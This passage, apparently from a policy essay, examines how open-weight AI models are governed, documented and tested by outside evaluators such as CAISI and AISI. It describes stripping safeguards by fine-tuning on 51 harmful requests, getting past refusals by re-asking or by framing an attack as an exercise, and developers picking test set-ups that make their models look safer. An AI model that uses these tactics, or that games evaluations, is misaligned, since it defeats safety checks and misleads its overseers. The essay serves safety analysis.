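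Briefly keeping a software flaw secret gives the maintainers time to write a fix. If a researcher finds a cheap way to strip an open-weight model's safeguards, there is no such fix to wait for, and publishing the full method could help attackers for as long as the weights are useful. Researchers could publish the attack's cost and seriousness without the instructions, but this would make their claim harder to check.

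The comparison works better for faults that hurt the model's own users, because honest users want them fixed. These faults include a flaw in the program that runs the model, a tampered copy under a familiar name, and a hidden phrase that makes the model leak a company's data. Signed weights would help users avoid tampered copies, and they could check a public record to see which versions to replace. A hidden phrase would still be hard to find, and removing it might require retraining.

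### What a steward for an open model could do

A foundation that supports an open-weight model might not count as a steward under the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires openly shared source code as well as an open licence. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* points out that it is legally unsettled whether copyright covers weights, and open-source licences depend on copyright. Legislators could avoid both problems by creating a separate role for models in the AI Act.

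Such a steward would be most useful for a project like BigScience, whose contributors began to disperse around the time of the release. It could keep signed copies of each version and records of the training data, filtering and safety tests. It could also provide a permanent address for reports of misuse or broken safeguards, and warn hosting sites, companies that use the model and developers of successor models when it receives a serious report.

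The steward could also arrange one set of tests for everyone who relies on the model. The act would let manufacturers and public bodies pay for a software attestation, and they could fund model tests the same way. If ten companies shared the $200,000 assumed earlier for a modest set of dangerous-capability tests, each would pay $20,000. A volunteer project could then have evidence it could not afford alone. The companies would have to accept that the tests might delay the model's release or show that nobody should release it.

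A steward would have no more control over downloaded copies than a company has. It could delay a release only if it controlled the finished weights, and it could not control them in a training run like Covenant-72B's, where the contributors already hold them.

The software steward's duties do not include testing the product, so copying them unchanged would not produce a safety demonstration. The act can impose such light duties on stewards partly because manufacturers take on heavier ones when they put free software into products they sell. A hospital's supplier could do the same for a medical product built on an open model, but an attacker downloads the weights directly, with no manufacturer between the project and the misuse. A steward with light duties would probably be enough for a weak model, but a model near the frontier would also need someone to test it before publication and withhold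 the weights if necessary. That job is closer to a manufacturer's, and some foundations would refuse it.

### Who answers for the software

The act gives manufacturers and stewards very different answers to the four questions.

| Question | Manufacturer | Steward |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence does it produce? | A risk assessment, technical documentation and a declaration of conformity | A security policy, and reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents |
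| Who checks it? | The manufacturer for most products, an outside body for some important ones, and national authorities afterwards | National authorities |
| Who can stop the release? | An outside body, where the act requires its approval; authorities can later order a withdrawal or recall | Nobody in advance; authorities can order the steward to correct a breach of its duties |
| Who answers for failures? | The manufacturer, which can face fines and claims for compensation | The steward has to correct breaches of its own duties but pays no fines |

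The act also has a better test than the AI Act for when someone who alters a product takes over responsibility for it. A person who makes a "substantial modification" and supplies the result commercially becomes its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes its intended purpose, however little work it took. Under the AI Act, the Commission looks instead at how much computing the modification used.

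A similar commercial test for models could cover a company that spends $200 removing a model's refusals and then sells access to the result. It would not cover a hobbyist who posts the same modified model for free. If legislators dropped the commercial condition, they would have to decide how to treat the many people who share harmless modifications without pay, whom the Cyber Resilience Act deliberately excludes.

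## What open-weight developers disclose and what outside testers find

The Cyber Resilience Act lets makers of some open-source products publish their technical documentation instead of undergoing an outside examination. A similar rule for open-weight models would work only if developers documented the right things, and few do. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND Corporation paper by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), reviewed how 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026 were evaluated. A family is a group of related models, usually of different sizes. The paper argues that existing evaluation practices, largely designed for closed models, miss risks particular to open weights. It proposes four approaches, PE1 to PE4, in proportion to those risks. Only one of the 37 families met all four, and most met none.

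A model family that met none may still be harmless, because the review assessed how developers test their models, not how dangerous the models are. But the result fits what other researchers have found in developers' documents.

### What the documents leave out

Casper and colleagues identified the ten organisations with the most model downloads on Hugging Face by October 2025. They then checked the documentation for the most popular model family each had released that year for five kinds of safety measure.

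| Safety measure | Families that mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Tracing copies and their origins after release | 0 |

Even the six mentions of training data provide little information. Those for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 are one to three sentences long, and some of the others describe later safety training instead of filtering of the initial data. Developers mention none of the five measures for four model families, including DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5. Casper also co-wrote the RAND review, so the two surveys are not fully independent.

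Casper and colleagues accept that developers may do things they don't write down, and that some of the methods may be too immature to use. Immaturity is a fair excuse for not training a model to resist tampering, since most attempts have failed, but a weaker one for not testing a model after tampering, because free software for a basic test has existed since 2025.

*Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), part of a Future of Life Institute safety index, also covers two of the developers. It lists no tamper-resistant safeguards for the published weights of GLM-4.6 or Qwen3. However, the index cites the models' Hugging Face pages, so this may reflect the same lack of disclosure by the developers.

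American developers sometimes disclose little too. When Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026, the software developer Simon Willison thought its model card was much shorter than he expected from an American laboratory. The separate document on training data was even shorter, and too vague for anyone to check whether the company had removed hazardous biology. According to Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, it mostly says that the data came from the open internet, public repositories and third parties, and that some of it may be under copyright.

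Thinking Machines disclosed enough about Inkling for outsiders to estimate its training compute. The model uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. Assuming six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12), or 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The estimate is too rough to prove that Inkling exceeded that level, but it gives the AI Office good reason to ask Thinking Machines whether it did.

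### What a reader needs to check a result

A test score means little without an account of how the testers got it. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a good example of such an account.

CAISI names the exact version of the model it ran, a compressed one that Z.AI appears to serve to its own customers. It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers, and reproduced two of Z.AI's published scores to check its setup. For each test, it describes the tasks, the scoring rule and the margin of error, and gives the scores of named rival models. It also states which safeguards were switched on. Without that detail, a reader can't tell whether a model was unable to do a task or refused to do it.

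Small changes in how a model is tested can change its score. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on the mathematics tests when CAISI left out a prompt supplied by Z.AI. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, the model scored 21.4% in this report and 24% in a joint report by CAISI and its British counterpart later that month. A developer that wanted its model to look safe could choose the set-ups that produce lower scores, and a reader who saw only the final score would not know.

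### How much the safeguards were hiding

Outsiders can remove the safeguards from a model with published weights and measure what the model can do without them. Researchers at FAR.AI, which later tested Inkling, built *The Safety Gap Toolkit* for this purpose. They tried several ways of removing safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. One method was to fine-tune the models on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers.

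For biology, the researchers multiplied the model's accuracy on questions related to biological weapons by the share of dangerous biology requests it agrees to answer. They call the product "effective dangerous capability", and the safety gap is the difference in this product before and after the safeguards are removed. Suppose a small model answers 30% of the questions correctly and a large one 70%, and each complies with 5% of requests before fine-tuning and 95% afterwards.

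| | Before | After | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1.5% | 28.5% | 27 points |
| Large model | 3.5% | 66.5% | 63 points |

With their refusals intact, the two models look almost equally safe, but the large one can give far more harmful help once it stops refusing. The researchers found roughly this pattern in real models, where the safety gap widened with size. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a summary of the project, describes a case study of this kind on Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

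The measure exaggerates the danger of weak models. The biology questions are multiple-choice with four options, so a model with no biology knowledge that never refused would still score about 25% by guessing. The measure may also understate what a determined attacker could do with any model, because it leaves out the extra biology training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss. Still, testers with few resources can use the toolkit to answer a question that the developers of nine of the ten model families in Casper and colleagues' survey did not address.

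### Government tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models

Government testers have mostly tested the models as published. In the July study that estimated the gap between open and closed models, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks. A data analyst with little knowledge of security could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest usually required more than ten years' experience. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

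AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not a leading model for hacking even then. But a run cost only $1.19, so an attacker could afford many. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused one of the shorter tasks, but AISI got it to comply by asking again.

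CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. In a test of political censorship, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. These results are useful to a company choosing a model, but they are of little help in judging whether the weights were safe to publish, because CAISI did not report on the model's safeguards or on biological weapons.

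Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together between those dates. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In one of ten attempts it took over the whole network. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way through, so the result shows little beyond an ability to attack small, badly protected businesses. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any code it chose on the target, which is the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so in about 20 of 41 cases.

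Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop any of this work. The institutes could run only some of their hacking tests because of Moonshot's hosting arrangements, and they based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

### Three verdicts on GLM-5.2

Several groups tested GLM-5.2, and their findings on whether it refuses dangerous requests seem at first to conflict. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that it refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which drew on a TechCrunch report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. AISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards barely hindered its testing, while CAISI's results are more mixed.

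| CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose | It refused most, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
| 10 tasks in building a working attack on a software flaw | It refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | It answered more than American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models |

The hacking results are compatible if GLM-5.2 reacts to stated intentions, refusing someone who announces a plan to sabotage a company but helping someone who asks for the same attack as a technical exercise. Any competent criminal would present the request as an exercise, so the second row matters more than the first. A developer that published only the first test could have made the model look quite safe.

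The biology result has a different weakness. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a wrong answer about growing a virus counts the same as an equally detailed correct one.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, though well behind the best closed ones. It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI's results also gave reason to doubt Z.AI's claim that the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a software test that CAISI had written itself, so that the model could not have trained on it, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Z.AI had reported no results on hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. Because the weights were published, CAISI could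 test all three without access to Z.AI's own service.

CAISI's testing does not cover the worst case, because CAISI did not test a copy of the model with the refusals removed. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The *Singapore Consensus* calls testing under malicious fine-tuning uncommon in practice, and CAISI did not do it either.

### How late the results came

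The delays between release and results varied a good deal.

| Model | Weights published | Results published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 2025 (*The Safety Gap Toolkit*) | At least five months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 (CAISI) | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | About April 2026 | July 2026 (AISI) | About three months |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 (CAISI) | 31 days |
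| Kimi K3 | Late July 2026 | 23 July 2026 (UK AISI and CAISI) | Days before the planned release |

CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 in 22 days and published the results nine days later (CAISI, 2026). That was fast, but a month is still a long time when anyone can copy the model file in an afternoon.

No developer withheld its weights because of these tests. Kimi K3 is the clearest example, because its results came out while Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. According to a timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), Moonshot released them in July, as planned. It may well have judged that a model so far behind the best American ones was acceptable to publish. The institutes gave no opinion on whether Moonshot should release the weights, and they had no power to stop it.

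Z.AI released GLM-5.2 without publishing hacking results or, according to The Next Web, a safety framework for the model. A month after CAISI's report, it released hacking scores for GLM-5.3 and, as Axios reported, held back the weights for two weeks. The outside tests may have made Z.AI more careful, or it may have been alarmed by its own results.

### Who can do the checking

Open weights allow more kinds of checks. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* finds that most studies involving fine-tuning or a model's internals needed the weights, because the access that closed developers sell is too limited. A tester with a downloaded copy can also repeat an experiment on the same model a year later, while a hosted model may have changed or disappeared. CAISI tested the capabilities of closed models using versions with the outer safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot get.

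Permission is not the only obstacle for outside testers. Running a model the size of GLM-5.2 takes a rack of expensive chips, but testers can rent these, and AISI's estimate of $46 for a long hacking run suggests that computing is not the main cost. It is harder to build a realistic network to attack, or to write biology questions that are not already on the internet. Governments and a handful of nonprofits can do this. A university group that wants to test whether a model helps with a pathogen also needs people who understand the model's answers and a safe place to store those answers.

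Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise to avoid legal action against good-faith testers, and even put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

Outside testers' results can also be hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that alter a model, describes a crisis of "reproducible and realistic evaluation", because researchers choose different attacks, assumptions and measures. Two laboratories can test the same safeguard in good faith and reach opposite conclusions, as happened with TAR.

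Some results should not be published in full. CAISI keeps its biology questions private because they would help an attacker and would no longer work as a test once developers had trained on them. Readers therefore have to take CAISI's word for the result, just as they have to take a developer's, and published weights don't help them much if the only informative test is secret.

### What late findings are good for

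Supporters of openness reply that a finding made after release can still be valuable. The companies that signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* expect outside researchers to help improve open models over time.

Developers can fix the next model, but hosting companies can act sooner. If a host learns that GLM-5.2 will build attacks on request, it can put a filter in front of the model. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open model that screens text and images, for this kind of use. This filter protects only the host's own service, but businesses and casual users mostly rely on hosted services for very large models.

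Defenders are the third and most disputed group. AISI's estimate of the gap gives a hospital or a bank some idea of how long it has to prepare. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July, and its head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He says a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

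Papadatos has the stronger argument about hospitals. Delangue's argument works for Hugging Face because it has skilled engineers and can change its own systems overnight, but a warning is less useful to recipients who are less able to act on it. The case for late findings is even weaker for biological weapons, because there is no equivalent of a software patch to install.

### Showing the evidence to an evaluator in confidence

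As a compromise, a developer could show an outside evaluator what it cannot safely show everyone. Before release, it would hand over the weights, the full test results, the scores that would have counted as too dangerous, and details of how it filtered the training data. The evaluator would repeat some of the tests, try its own attacks, and publish its conclusion and methods without the dangerous details.

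This would address several of the difficulties. The evaluator could see the biology questions and judge their quality. If the developer had deliberately made a dangerous copy of the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, the evaluator could examine it without anyone releasing it. The evaluator would also have the results while the weights were still private. If Moonshot had given the two institutes Kimi K3's weights in July, they could have run their full set of hacking tests and fine-tuned the model as well.

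Sharing weights and training details with an evaluator is risky for the developer, because any extra copy of the weights could be stolen and details of the training data could help a competitor. An evaluator therefore has to be able to protect what it receives, as well as having the skill to use it and no stake in the result. Government institutes come closest to meeting these requirements, but a Chinese company might hesitate to give unreleased weights to an American agency, and an American company might be at least as reluctant to give them to a Chinese one. A nonprofit or an institute in the developer's own country might be easier to agree on.

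The time outside reviewers get is just as important. Some have had no access before release, some less than a week, and some more than 20 business days. A reviewer with four days can check a few scores but cannot attempt a serious fine-tuning attack.

The arrangement also depends on who controls the published conclusion. METR saw an unpublished draft of OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss and had to leave out a reference to it. Hiding an evaluator's disagreement mainly protects the developer, unlike hiding a hazardous recipe, which protects the public. A contract could let the developer ask the evaluator to remove hazardous or proprietary details, while leaving the evaluator free to publish its verdict, the tests it ran, how much time it had and that it removed something.

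Companies that sign the EU's code of practice send the AI Office more information than the public sees, while laws in California and New York let developers publish summaries. Neither arrangement guarantees that anyone will repeat a developer's tests before the weights are released.

Confidential review suits open-weight models better than closed ones in one respect, because anyone with enough skill and equipment can later download the weights and try to prove the evaluator wrong. This gives the evaluator a strong reason to be careful. The public may never be able to check an evaluation of a closed model.
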